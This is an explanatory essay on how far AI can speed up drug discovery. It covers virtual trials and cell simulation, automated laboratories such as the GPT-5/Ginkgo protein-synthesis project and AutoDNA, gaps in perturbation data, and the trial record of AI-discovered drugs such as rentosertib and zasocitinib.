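Here V is the organ's volume, C the drug's concentration there, Q the blood flow, C_blood the concentration in the arriving blood, and K the ratio of the drug's concentration in the organ to its concentration in blood at equilibrium. Physiologists have measured volumes and flows for decades, and laboratories can estimate K for a new drug. Such a model can predict drug levels in children, in people with liver disease, or in patients who take another medicine that slows the drug's breakdown. When the FDA approved the cancer drug ibrutinib in 2013, the prescribing information included simulated results for drug interactions the company had not tested in people. The model predicts how much of a drug reaches each organ, but not whether the drug treats the disease.

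Heart models also build on well-understood processes. A heartbeat depends on electrical currents through channels in the heart's muscle cells, and some drugs cause a dangerous rhythm by blocking these channels. *Human In Silico Drug Trials Demonstrate Higher Accuracy than Animal Models in Predicting Clinical Pro-Arrhythmic Cardiotoxicity* (Passini et al., 2017) simulated 62 drugs in 1,213 versions of a human heart cell with slightly different currents, using laboratory measurements of how strongly each drug blocked the channels. The simulations identified which drugs were risky with 89% accuracy.

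A simulated trial applies the same idea to a population. Researchers create virtual patients who differ in weight, anatomy or the course of their disease, treat some of them and compare the outcomes. Badano and colleagues (2018) at the FDA used 2,986 simulated patients to compare two methods of breast imaging, and reached the same conclusion as a trial with real patients and radiologists. This worked partly because physicists understand well how X-rays pass through tissue.

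Regulators accept simulation mainly for questions of this kind. In 2008 the FDA allowed developers of automated insulin pumps to test their control software on a simulator with 300 virtual diabetes patients instead of on animals. It also accepts simulations of how medical implants heat up inside an MRI scanner. In 2022 the US Congress removed the requirement to test drugs on animals before human trials, and listed computer models among the alternatives. But these uses replace animal tests or small supporting studies. For a drug with a new mechanism, regulators still expect evidence of benefit from real patients. (Companies also use forecasts for individual patients to reduce the size of control arms, which still leaves a trial to run.)

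For example, if a simulated trial of an Alzheimer's drug is based on the assumption that a certain protein causes cognitive decline, then a drug that removes the protein will help every virtual patient. Adding a million virtual patients would make the result more precise but would not test the assumption.

### Could enough intelligence make experiments unnecessary?

On one view, researchers run experiments only because they cannot yet calculate the answers. Cells obey physical laws that scientists already know. In 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind all of chemistry were known and the difficulty lay in solving the equations. A sufficiently intelligent AI might overcome that difficulty. AlphaFold shows that a shortcut can replace a calculation that once seemed hopeless.

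Simulating a cell atom by atom takes an enormous amount of computation. A standard simulation advances in steps of about two femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), so simulating one second takes 5 × 10^14 steps. A human cell contains about 10^14 atoms. Even if each atom needed only one operation per step, a computer that performs 10^18 operations a second would take about 140 million years to simulate one cell for one day. Real simulations need far more operations, even though standard ones simplify the physics.

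Intelligence can greatly reduce the computation these simulations need. Modellers can treat groups of atoms as single objects, ignore water or replace a detailed process with a simple rule, and a more capable AI would surely find better simplifications. But someone has to know which details can be left out safely. AlphaFold learned its shortcut from 170,000 experiments, and the heart model relies on decades of work on which electrical currents matter.

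Researchers often don't know which details a simplified model can safely leave out. In 2016 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute built a bacterium with only 473 genes, close to the fewest it needed to live and grow well, but they did not know what 149 of those genes did. Human cells have about 20,000 genes that code for proteins. Doctors learned around 1960 that thalidomide caused severe birth defects, but researchers identified the main protein responsible only in 2010. A simplified model built in 2005 would have left out that protein's role, and nothing in the model's results would have shown that anything was missing.

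A full simulation of every atom needs fewer biological assumptions, so it could in principle reveal an unknown mechanism, but it requires far too much computing. A simpler simulation is feasible but can include only the mechanisms that researchers know or a model can learn from data. More intelligence can find a missing mechanism without new experiments only if existing results already point to it.

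Even a perfect simulator would need accurate data on the patient's initial state. Suppose a tumour of a billion cells contains 1,000 that resist a drug. If they are evenly spread, a biopsy of 10,000 cells has about a 1% chance of including one. The simulator predicts a cure if the resistant cells are left out of its starting data, but if they are included, it predicts that the drug kills the rest and the tumour returns to its old size after about 20 doublings, or 20 months if the cells double monthly. If the biopsy misses them, no amount of reasoning about it can settle which outcome will occur. An AI could estimate the odds from data on earlier patients, and a more sensitive blood test might detect the cells.

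Models can sometimes fill in missing measurements from related ones. *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states* (Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues) describes a model that predicts how changes in DNA affect gene activity in specific cell types, including many that laboratories have measured in too few people to study directly. At the same precision, it found twice as many of the variants that alter gene activity as earlier models did. This works because different people and cells share much of their biology. Models cannot use this shared biology to recover a fact specific to one patient, such as whether those 1,000 resistant cells exist. Some future events also depend on chance. A mutation that will arise next year does not exist to be measured today, so a simulator can give only its probability.

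Researchers also have to check a simulator against real outcomes before relying on it. A model meant to predict heart attacks over ten years has to be tested against data from people followed for ten years. Past trials and long-running health studies can supply much of that data immediately, as they did for the heart model's 62 drugs, but they provide little evidence about new kinds of treatment. The first few drugs of a new kind would still need trials of the usual length, and only later ones could benefit from the simulator if it had predicted those trials' results well.

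### Removing the worst candidates

Simulation can be useful long before it replaces a trial. Even a model that is often wrong may help researchers rule out many candidates that have no chance of working, which leaves more laboratory time and trial places for the rest.

CellGemma's developers used the model to look for compounds that would make thyroid cancer cells display more of a protein called GPNMB, so that engineered immune cells could find and kill them. The model screened 15,000 compounds virtually, and the team tested only some of them in the laboratory. These tests identified compounds that increased GPNMB and helped the immune cells kill the cancer cells. The effects varied between cell lines, and the results don't show that the treatment would work in patients.

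The same approach could help before human trials. Of 1,000 drugs that enter Phase I at today's success rate, about 125 win approval. Suppose a simulation could screen out half of the 875 that would fail, but also wrongly rejected a tenth of the 125 that would succeed. About 550 drugs would enter trials and about 112 would win approval, so companies would need to test roughly five drugs in humans per approval instead of eight.

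The benefit disappears if the model rejects good and bad drugs at the same rate. A company may not notice this, because it never finds out what a rejected drug would have done. It can check by sending a few randomly chosen rejects to the next stage anyway. This is cheap in the laboratory, but in human trials it is expensive and often hard to justify, since patients would receive drugs that the model predicts will fail.

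## Can automated laboratories produce the missing data fast enough?

The leading teams in the 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge relied on data from earlier experiments that altered the same genes in other cells. Nobody has yet done such experiments on most types of human cell. Doing them by hand is slow, so companies and universities are building self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out.

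### How the loop works

A self-driving laboratory repeats four steps:

1. An AI model proposes a batch of experiments, based on earlier results and published work.
2. Software checks that the robots can carry out the plan and turns it into instructions for each machine.
3. Robots mix the liquids, move samples between instruments and take measurements.
4. The results go back to the model, which revises its ideas and proposes the next batch.

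Robots can test hundreds of mixtures at once and work through the night, and a good model chooses fewer experiments that are unlikely to work. Automation also shortens the gap between rounds. If a reaction takes 20 hours and a scientist needs the rest of the week to analyse the results and set up the next batch, the laboratory runs one round a week. Cutting the analysis and setup to four hours would allow seven. Making them instant would allow only about eight, because the reaction still takes 20 hours.

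The table shows how many rounds would fit into ten years if each had to start after the previous round's result, based on typical waiting times.

| Experiment | Wait for a result | Most successive rounds in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical reaction without living cells | 20 hours | About 4,400 |
| Dividing human cells, observed for a week | 7 days | About 520 |
| Nerve cells grown from stem cells | 2 months | 60 |
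| Mice followed until they die | About 2.5 years | 4 |

A laboratory could follow a thousand groups of mice at once, but if each study lasted a mouse's lifetime, it could use one study's results to design the next only three times in a decade. Zitnik (2026) writes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that AI systems in biomedicine have to learn from feedback that is sparse, delayed and noisy. Laboratories have confirmed several of these systems' findings, but Zitnik says the evidence for a complete loop, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, is still often anecdotal.

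### GPT-5 and protein production

The best-documented case is a collaboration between OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with an automated laboratory in Boston. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how OpenAI's GPT-5 model searched for cheaper recipes for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in an extract from broken-up bacteria instead of in living cells. A recipe combines the extract with DNA, salts, sugars, amino acids and other ingredients.

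GPT-5 designed plates with 384 tiny wells, each plate testing 78 recipes four times. In six rounds over six months, the robots tested about 29,500 recipes on 480 plates. The cheapest recipe made a standard fluorescent protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 calculated for the best published recipe, and produced 27% more protein per litre. Only two of the 480 plates had serious design errors.

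It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from GPT-5. The $698 comes from another team's published figures, not from a side-by-side test. Before the fourth round, Ginkgo's staff improved the bacterial extract and the DNA. GPT-5 also gained internet access, data analysis tools and the paper describing the published recipe. Results then improved sharply, but the changes came too close together to separate their effects.

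The extract and DNA also made up over 90% of the cost of the published recipe, and Ginkgo's standard protocol used less of both in every well, regardless of what GPT-5 proposed. By the paper's figures, the smaller amounts account for roughly half of the saving. The rest came from cheaper ingredients and a higher yield. The paper doesn't compare GPT-5 with human experts or a conventional optimisation program using the same robots.

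People prepared and loaded the materials, wrote the robots' protocols and bought the extra ingredients that GPT-5 suggested. They also ran the final tests by hand in 2-millilitre tubes, where more oxygen reaches the reaction than in the robots' 384-well plates. Even in this simple system, yields in the plates were an imperfect guide to yields in the tubes, which were the results that mattered. The $422 recipe produced 3.04 grams per litre in a tube but only 0.29 in a plate. Among the six best recipes, it had the lowest yield in plates and the joint highest in tubes.

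One of the new recipes made detectable amounts of nine of 12 other proteins, so the improvement only partly carried over. All of the paper's authors work for OpenAI or Ginkgo, and its only evidence for the saving is the two companies' own measurements.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes iteration as the bottleneck in much of life science. The project suggests that iteration could be much faster. Its six rounds took six months, although six 20-hour incubations add up to only five days. Each round probably needed several batches, but most of the time went on other tasks, such as preparing materials, waiting for machines and fixing problems with the process. The last three rounds together took only two months.

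### AutoDNA and other systems

Shanghai Jiao Tong University gave a stronger demonstration of automation in November 2026, when *Nature* published a study of its AutoDNA system. A user describes an experiment in ordinary language, and a central AI agent assigns other agents to search the literature, choose chemicals, and program and control the machines. According to 新浪网's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026), AutoDNA can coordinate more than 20 types of instrument. It first tests its code in a simulation, which once detected an instruction to measure a sample that was not yet in the machine.

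In its longest reported run, AutoDNA stored digital information in 78 strands of DNA, then read the strands and recovered the information exactly. 江 (2026), in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*, reports that the run took 11,382 machine operations over 203.5 hours, or about one operation a minute for eight and a half days. People mainly cleared waste and restocked supplies when the system prompted them.

AutoDNA also improved a method of making DNA with enzymes until each letter was added successfully 97.8% of the time on average, which matched the published results of human experts. When several experiments ran side by side, its scheduling cut the total time to about a third. James Zou of Stanford assessed the work as an outsider, without replicating it, in a commentary published alongside the study. He called for standard connections between AI agents and instruments, because otherwise each self-driving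 laboratory might remain a custom engineering project.

Other projects are closer to medicine but rely more on people or have less evidence behind them. Robin, a system described by the nonprofit FutureHouse in 2025, looked for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of vision loss. It chose drugs to test and analysed the results, but people carried out every experiment. It eventually proposed ripasudil, an eye drug already used in Japan for glaucoma. The evidence came from cultured cells, so it remained unclear whether ripasudil helps patients with the disease.

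Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden connected language models to Eve, a robot built for drug discovery. Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, describes how the system chose questions about brewer's yeast, recommended experiments and learned from the results, while people set the priorities and judged what the findings meant. The university gives no figures for how much faster this was. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* reports that AI agents working with laboratory robots found molecules that bind very tightly to proteins involved in cancer, but these molecules still have to pass all the later tests of a drug.

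Robots also need maintenance. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes laboratories that run around the clock with students on call. Language models are also far from perfect at planning laboratory work. On a test by the software company Benchling of how well models improve experimental protocols, the best model scored about 59% and most scored in the 40s (Dogum, *Datapoints Summit 2026 Highlights*).

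Automated laboratories have so far been most successful at tasks with a quick, clear measure of success, such as how much protein was made or whether stored data was recovered intact. Robots are therefore well suited to producing the very large numbers of standard measurements that models of cells need.

### What the largest datasets contain

Laboratories have begun to produce perturbation data on a large scale. The figures in the table come from Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence*, the companion to an essay by Daphne Koller, the founder of insitro.

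| Dataset | Cells | What researchers changed | Cell types or lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replogle and colleagues (2022) | 2.5 million | 9,866 genes | 2 |
| X-Atlas/Orion (2025) | 8 million | All protein-coding genes | 2 |
| Tahoe-100M (2025) | Over 100 million | About 1,100 drug treatments | 50 |
| X-Atlas/Pisces (2026) | 25.6 million | Genes across the genome | 16 |

Larger collections are coming. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation, launched its Billion Cells Project in 2025, and Illumina's Billion Cell Atlas has a similar goal. But genetic screens are still expensive, and California Life Sciences' *Causal Graphs* estimates that they contain at most a tenth as many cells as collections of undisturbed cells. Tahoe-100M narrows that gap only for cells treated with drugs.

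A dataset's cell count is also a poor guide to how much of human biology it covers. All of Tahoe-100M's cells come from cancer cell lines, which laboratories use because they keep dividing. The human body has several hundred cell types, and many do not grow well outside it. Pisces improves on this by including stem cells made from ordinary adult cells, and cells developing from them. But turning adult cells back into stem cells erases many signs of age, which is a serious drawback for research on ageing.

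These datasets also contain little information about how cells change over time. The usual way of measuring gene activity destroys the cell, so researchers can measure each cell only once and must use other cells to infer how the response develops. The datasets also lack human variety. Each cell line comes from one person, so 50 lines represent at most 50 people, and cancer has heavily altered the genes of many lines.

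### Koller's thousandfold gap

In her August 2026 essay *Drug Discovery Has No Magic Wands*, Koller argued that drug discovery needs roughly a thousand times more data. The essay builds on her view that AI often designs good drugs for the wrong targets, which insitro's *Introducing Deep Phenotype* describes as building "better keys" for the "wrong locks".

According to DeepTech深科技's *机器学习先驱Daphne Koller警告：AI制药不是魔法棒* (2026), papers describe only experiments that people have already done, so reading more of them won't supply the missing data. Observing more patients is not enough either. A protein may be common in diseased tissue because it causes the disease or because the disease produces it, and a drug against it would help only in the first case. To tell the difference, researchers need to change something and measure what happens.

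Deep Phenotype calculates that turning down each human protein-coding gene in each type of cell would take about 10 million different experiments, since humans have about 19,400 such genes and several hundred cell types. Laboratories have tested about 10,000 different changes, almost all of them in cell lines, so the paper puts the gap at a factor of 1,000. Testing every pair of genes would raise that factor to ten million or more.

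But this calculation compares two different kinds of count. The 10 million includes every combination of gene and cell type, while the 10,000 includes each change only once, however many cell types researchers tested it in. If Pisces covered nearly all genes in all 16 of its cell types, it alone contains about 300,000 combinations, which would make the gap about thirtyfold.

Producing the number of cells needed is also feasible. Orion and Pisces used about 80 to 200 cells per combination, so 10 million combinations would need about one to two billion cells. If preparing and sequencing each cell cost ten cents, the total would be $100 million to $200 million. At a dollar per cell, it would be $1 billion to $2 billion. The actual total would probably be higher, because many cell types are hard to obtain and keep alive. For comparison, Sertkaya and colleagues estimated the full cost of one approved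 drug at $879 million.

However, Koller's count leaves out doses, time, disease and differences between people. Including three levels of change, three time points and cells from 20 donors would multiply the 10 million by 180. The gap would then be about 6,000-fold, even if all of Pisces counts. The estimate therefore depends mostly on what a complete dataset must include. Deep Phenotype maintains that the conclusion would hold even if every figure were wrong by a factor of 100, but an error that large could reduce a thousandfold gap to tenfold.

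The essay's other measure, a data storage target of 10 to 100 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), is even less informative. DeepTech深科技 reports that insitro already has over 20 petabytes of data from automated cell experiments, which would meet the target, but nobody claims the company has a complete map of human cells. Koller also has a commercial interest in the argument, since insitro's business depends on producing such data.

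Researchers may not need to run every experiment, because related cells often respond in similar ways and a model could choose the experiments whose results it can least predict. Greka (2026), in *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology*, proposes focusing on "nodes", mechanisms that several diseases share and that drugs could act on. If such mechanisms are common, a much smaller set of experiments could still help with many diseases.

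### How long would it take?

If the amount of data grows by a constant factor g each year, the time needed for a thousandfold increase is

years = ln(1,000) ÷ ln(g)

With a fixed budget, g depends on how fast the cost per cell falls. No long, consistent record of that cost exists, but sequencing is one of its main components. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, sequencing a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022. Most of that drop came before 2012, and the cost fell only about 16-fold from 2012 to 2022. The table compares these rates with the growth of the largest perturbation datasets.

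| Rate of growth | Factor per year | Years to grow 30-fold | Years to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequencing cost, 2012–2022 | 1.3 | 12 | 25 |
| Sequencing cost, 2001–2022 | 1.8 | 6 | 12 |
| Largest genetic screens, 2022–2026 | 1.8 | 6 | 12 |
| Largest screens of any kind, 2022–2025 | 3.4 | 3 | 6 |

The last row is the least reliable because it compares a genetic screen with a drug screen. The rates for datasets are based on only two or three studies each, and reflect increased spending as well as lower costs. A tenfold increase in funding would shorten the 25 years to about 17, and AI could shorten it further by reducing labour and wasted experiments.

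At these rates, a map of single-gene changes across human cell types could plausibly exist within about a decade. Only the fastest rate in the table would produce a thousandfold increase within the five to ten years of Amodei's forecast. Growth may also slow once laboratories run out of cells that are easy to culture.

### Data from whole bodies

Even a thousandfold increase would leave much of the problem unsolved, because Koller's estimate covers only cells. Deep Phenotype states that the estimate excludes the work of linking changes in cells to outcomes in patients. In most diseases, several cell types affect one another over years. A good drug can also fail because too little of it reaches the diseased tissue, but researchers rarely measure that amount in people.

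Late trial failures give a rough idea of how much this missing knowledge matters. Deep Phenotype cites a study of 640 new drugs that entered pivotal trials (the large trials meant to support approval) between 1998 and 2008. Of these drugs, 54% failed. Lack of benefit accounted for 57% of the failures and safety for 17%, a total of about three quarters, which is close to the share that Filipova and colleagues attribute to biology. Better cell data might have predicted some of these failures, but the study does not show how many.

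Animal experiments provide data from whole bodies, but animals often differ from humans in ways that matter for the disease being studied. AlphaFold could learn from the proteins of every species because proteins fold according to the same physics in all of them, but Alzheimer's disease is much more specific to humans. The two most widely used mouse models of Alzheimer's reproduce only about 30% of the protein changes found in patients, and adding further features of the disease raises this to about 42%. Robots could monitor thousands of these mice, but the extra data would not correct for the differences between the mice and patients.

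Like Scannell, Koller sees little use in faster experiments unless their measure of success is closely related to benefit in patients. Clinical trials provide the best measure, but they can't be scaled up the way laboratory experiments can. The OpenAI and Ginkgo project tested about 29,500 recipes in six months. Testing that many drugs in average-sized Phase II trials would require almost seven million patients.

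Health records and genetic data provide evidence from whole people without new experiments, and AI can analyse far more of both than researchers could by hand. However, genetic data cannot show whether a treatment still helps once a person is ill.

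## How have drugs found with AI done in human trials?

More than 100 drugs that AI helped to find or design have entered human trials. None had full FDA approval by October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. So far they seem to pass Phase I more often than other drugs, and Phase II about as often.

### The overall record

The most widely cited count is a 2024 study by Jayatunga and colleagues from the Boston Consulting Group. They searched the pipelines of more than 100 companies built around AI and found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015, according to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*. Of the 24 that had finished Phase I, 21 succeeded, or about 87%. The historical rate is 40% to 65%, according to *Redefining drug discovery*. Only ten compounds had Phase II results, and four succeeded, close to the usual rate.

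Newer counts show a similar pattern. For AI-enabled programmes at small companies over the latest three years, Roland reports a Phase I success rate of 75%, well above that of similar companies' other programmes, and a Phase II rate level with theirs. Too few had got through Phase III to analyse. In 2026 Haque and Sai-Palm, in *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, counted 117 AI-enabled drugs from 63 companies that had entered human trials. Of these, 60 had completed Phase I and only eight had completed Phase II, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by a consultancy. (Completing a phase does not mean succeeding in it.)

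*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers an explanation based on what each phase tests. Phase I mainly tests the molecule, including whether it is safe and how the body handles it. Phase II tests whether acting on the drug's target helps patients. AI may have become good at designing molecules that do well in Phase I without becoming any better at choosing targets, which is also Koller's view.

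Better results in Phase I alone would still raise the chance of approval. If 87.5% of candidates passed Phase I and the later stages stayed at Sertkaya and colleagues' rates, a drug entering Phase I would have about an 18% chance of approval, up from 12.5%. At Roland's 75% pass rate, the chance would be about 16%. The data company PitchBook expects a rise from about 8% to 18%, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. Khairil, Koay and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Drug Discovery*, instead put the chance at the industry's usual 8% to 12%. Both estimates are projections, since hardly any drugs found with AI have finished Phase III.

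### How much can ten trials show?

Four successes in ten give only a rough estimate of the success rate. A standard method for small samples gives a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 74%, so the true rate could be anywhere from a third of the industry's 36% to about twice that figure.

Four successes in ten are also about equally likely under very different success rates. If the true rate were 29%, the industry average according to PitchBook, the chance of exactly four successes would be 19%. If it were 50%, the chance would be 21%. Ten trials are therefore too few to tell whether AI makes no difference in Phase II or raises the success rate by more than two thirds. The result does count against a very large effect, because if AI had doubled the 36% rate, the chance of four or fewer successes would be less than 4%.

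The Phase I result is firmer, with an interval of 68% to 97%. If the true rate were 60%, as in Sertkaya and colleagues' figures, the chance of 21 or more successes in 24 would be well under 1%. But the size of the advantage depends on the baseline used. AIAIAI.FYI quotes a rough FDA figure that about 70% of drugs move on from Phase I, which is not far below Roland's 75%.

It would take about 90 results to narrow the Phase II estimate to within ten percentage points either way. That figure accounts only for random variation and holds only if the drugs counted are a fair sample.

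### What the counts include

Companies use the label "AI-discovered" for different things. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* notes that it covers drugs for which AI only helped to find a starting molecule as well as drugs that AI shaped throughout. Jayatunga and colleagues also counted vaccines and old drugs for which AI had suggested a new use. Two years later, Haque and Sai-Palm found fewer drugs with a completed Phase II, although the field had grown, so the two counts probably use different definitions. Much of the outcome data in the 2024 count also comes from the companies, which have an interest in reporting successes.

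Most of the drugs also act on familiar targets. Roland says the largest group in IQVIA's analysis used AI to design a molecule, typically for a known target. Bender's group says the same of AI-derived programmes in general and adds that their chemistry tends to carry less risk of safety problems, as Singhera and colleagues report. Familiar targets and lower-risk chemistry would both raise success rates in Phase I whether or not AI contributed anything. A repurposed drug has an even bigger advantage in Phase I because people have already taken it safely. Familiar targets should also help in Phase II, so an average result there is slightly disappointing.

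Business decisions also make the figures harder to interpret. DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder from the British company Exscientia and its Japanese partner, was the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials. The early research took less than 12 months, against an industry average of about four and a half years. The partners dropped the drug after Phase I even though it appeared safe. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes that such decisions often reflect competition and strategy as well as trial results. In October 2025 Bristol Myers Squibb stopped work on another Exscientia drug while cutting costs.

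For example, if two of the six Phase II failures in the 2024 count had been business decisions, leaving them out would raise the success rate from 40% to 50%. But leaving out every such case would also be misleading, because companies seldom abandon a drug that works very well, and they may cite "strategic reasons" when the results were weak.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is the most informative case because AI both chose the target and designed the molecule. It is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that typically kills patients two to four years after diagnosis. Insilico's software identified the enzyme TNIK as a likely cause of the scarring, and a generative model then proposed molecules to block it. Getting from the target to a candidate for preclinical testing took about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor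 targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* gives the usual time as three to five years. After about another year of preparation, Insilico began a Phase I trial in 78 healthy volunteers in early 2022.

The Phase IIa trial, a small, early form of Phase II, involved 71 patients in China. Researchers randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, on top of their usual medicines (*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*). The trial mainly tested safety, but researchers also measured how much air patients could force out after a full breath. This volume rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on placebo (*The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*). The smallest change that matters to patients is about 80 millilitres.

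The difference of almost 119 millilitres is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 patients. If individual patients' changes had a standard deviation of 200 millilitres, the margin of error for the difference would be about 130 millilitres either way, so the true effect could be zero. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that progresses over years.

Insilico dosed the first patient in its Phase III trial in September 2026. The trial will compare a year of rentosertib with a year of placebo in about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres. If the groups are equal in size and patients vary as much as before, the uncertainty would fall to about 44 millilitres. The trial registry gives October 2029 as the expected date for the main results, more than seven and a half years after Phase I began. AI may have saved one and a half to three and a half years before the trials, but the trials will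 take about five times as long as the 18 months of discovery.

### Zasocitinib

Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib could become the first approved drug described as found with AI. The FDA is due to decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

Zasocitinib comes from Nimbus Therapeutics, which worked with the software company Schrödinger. They started around 2016, using physics-based calculations of how tightly a molecule binds to its target (IntuitionLabs). With the help of machine learning, Nimbus assessed more than 13,000 compounds and identified the drug in 2020. By late 2022 zasocitinib had good results from a Phase IIb trial, and Takeda agreed to pay $4 billion upfront for it (Fierce Biotech, *Takeda bets $4B upfront on Nimbus' phase 3-ready prospect*).

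Takeda then ran two Phase III trials, one with 1,108 people, according to RTTNews' *Takeda's Phase 3 Study of Oral Zasocitinib in Plaque Psoriasis*. After 16 weeks, 69% to 71% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. Zasocitinib also beat Sotyktu, Bristol Myers Squibb's psoriasis pill, in a direct comparison, according to *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (Gardner, 2026).

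These results are much stronger than rentosertib's, but they are little evidence of whether AI can find new targets. Both pills block TYK2, an enzyme involved in inflammation, and the FDA approved Sotyktu in 2022. BioPharma Dive reports that Nimbus's advantage was a more selective molecule, which the company argued would be safe at higher doses. Nimbus's head of research rejects the description "first AI-approved drug". The project will have taken about 11 years from the first calculations to the FDA's decision, well within the usual range for a new drug.

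### Recursion's dropped programmes and Verge's ALS drug

Recursion, a company in Utah, uses AI to analyse images of diseased cells and look for compounds that make them resemble healthy ones. In May 2025 it dropped three drugs that were already in trials. The best known, REC-994, was an existing compound that image analysis had suggested as a treatment for cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease in which clusters of leaky blood vessels form in the brain. Recursion's founders did that analysis before they started the company in 2013, but Phase II results came only in September 2024.

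In the REC-994 trial, the abnormal vessels shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose and 28% of those on placebo, according to IntuitionLabs. The trial had only 62 patients in three groups, so the gap amounts to a few people. *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that the drug appeared safe but that there was little evidence it worked. Rogelberg describes Recursion's decision to drop REC-994 and other drugs as cost-cutting after its merger with Exscientia, while the company called the decision "data-driven". PharmaVoice attributes it to disappointing results for REC-994 and a setback with one of the other drugs. How to count these drugs in a success rate depends on which explanation is right.

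Recursion is still testing REC-4881, a drug it licensed from Takeda after AI identified it as a possible treatment for an inherited disease that causes hundreds of polyps in the bowel. After about three months of treatment, the polyps had shrunk by a median of 43%.

Drugs can fail in trials even when AI finds their targets in human data. Instead of relying on animals, Verge Genomics used AI to search molecular data from patients' tissue for targets for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. The resulting drug, VRG50635, reached human trials after about four years of work and failed about two years later. In a small, early trial, it missed its main measure of benefit, and blood levels of a protein released by damaged nerve cells rose when they should have fallen.

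Almost every drug for ALS has failed, so one more failure is weak evidence against Verge's method. But the failure fits Koller's warning that researchers cannot separate the causes of a disease from its effects by observing diseased tissue.

### Is the record out of date?

Sceptics conclude that AI has sped up discovery without reducing failure in Phase II. Primack and Rychlewski (2026) report in *AI is not yet driving drug development* that investors have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, but that very few of the resulting medicines have got beyond Phase II. They cite Bender's group, which concluded that evidence of clinical impact is still limited.

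Optimists reply that these results come from old technology. Owl Posting's *Drugs currently in clinical trials will likely not be impacted by AI* explains that during trials a company can change the dose, the patients or the study design, but not the molecule. A trial result therefore reflects the tools researchers had when they designed the drug. Delphi Digital's *The AI-Designed Drug Pipeline* makes the same argument about the 2024 count, whose drugs predate current models. The dates support it. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, and Insilico had chosen rentosertib before DeepMind released AlphaFold's predictions in 2021.

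Newer companies are only now reaching trials. Endpoints News looked at 11 leading AI start-ups, mostly founded from 2018 to 2021, and found eight drugs in human testing, with 21 expected by the end of 2026. Isomorphic Labs, which DeepMind's parent company set up to build on AlphaFold, has postponed its first trials from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026. MedCity News (2026) calls the company the cleanest test of AlphaFold's approach in drug design. If each stage takes the average time reported by Sertkaya and colleagues, a drug that enters Phase I at the end of 2026 would finish Phase II in early 2031. If researchers began work on a new target in December 2026 and reached trials as quickly as Insilico did, they would have a Phase II result in the second half of 2033.

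Because of the lag, the existing record is a poor guide to the AI of 2026, but the lag is not evidence that newer drugs will do better. Their success depends on which tools have improved. More accurate protein structures and better-designed molecules should mainly help with safety and dosing, where AI-discovered drugs already do well. To raise success rates in Phase II, AI would also have to choose better targets, and for many diseases the data needed to do so do not exist. Even Robert Nelsen, a biotech investor who expects AI to transform the industry, told Primack and Rychlewski that models of biology need more data first.

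Delphi Digital makes another argument, which holds even if Phase II results never improve. It estimates that AI can produce a preclinical candidate for about an eighth of the cost and in about a third of the time. By Sertkaya and colleagues' figures, that would cut preclinical spending per approved drug from $139 million to about $17 million, saving 27% of the cash cost. It would not shorten trials, however, and Pearlman expects the extra candidates to crowd them.

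### Results that could settle the dispute

| Result | Expected | What AI contributed |
|---|---|---|
| FDA decision on zasocitinib | March 2027 | Helped find a better molecule for a proven target |
| End of the REC-4881 trial | 2027 | Suggested a new use for an existing drug |
| Phase III of GB-0895, Generate:Biomedicines' asthma antibody | Late 2028 to early 2029 | Improved an antibody against a known target |
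| Phase III of rentosertib | October 2029 | Chose the target and designed the molecule |

Neither approval of zasocitinib nor success for GB-0895 would help show which of the two views is right, because sceptics already accept that AI can help design good molecules. Rentosertib is a better test, but about two in three drugs pass Phase III anyway, so a single success would be only modest evidence that AI chooses targets well. A single failure would also be weak evidence against it.

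A larger set of Phase II results would be more useful. In Haque and Sai-Palm's count, 52 drugs had completed Phase I but not Phase II. If all of them go on to complete Phase II, most of the results should arrive by about 2029, bringing the total to around 60. The margin of error on the success rate would then be about 12 percentage points either way, which is small enough to detect a rise from 36% to 60%, but not to 45%.

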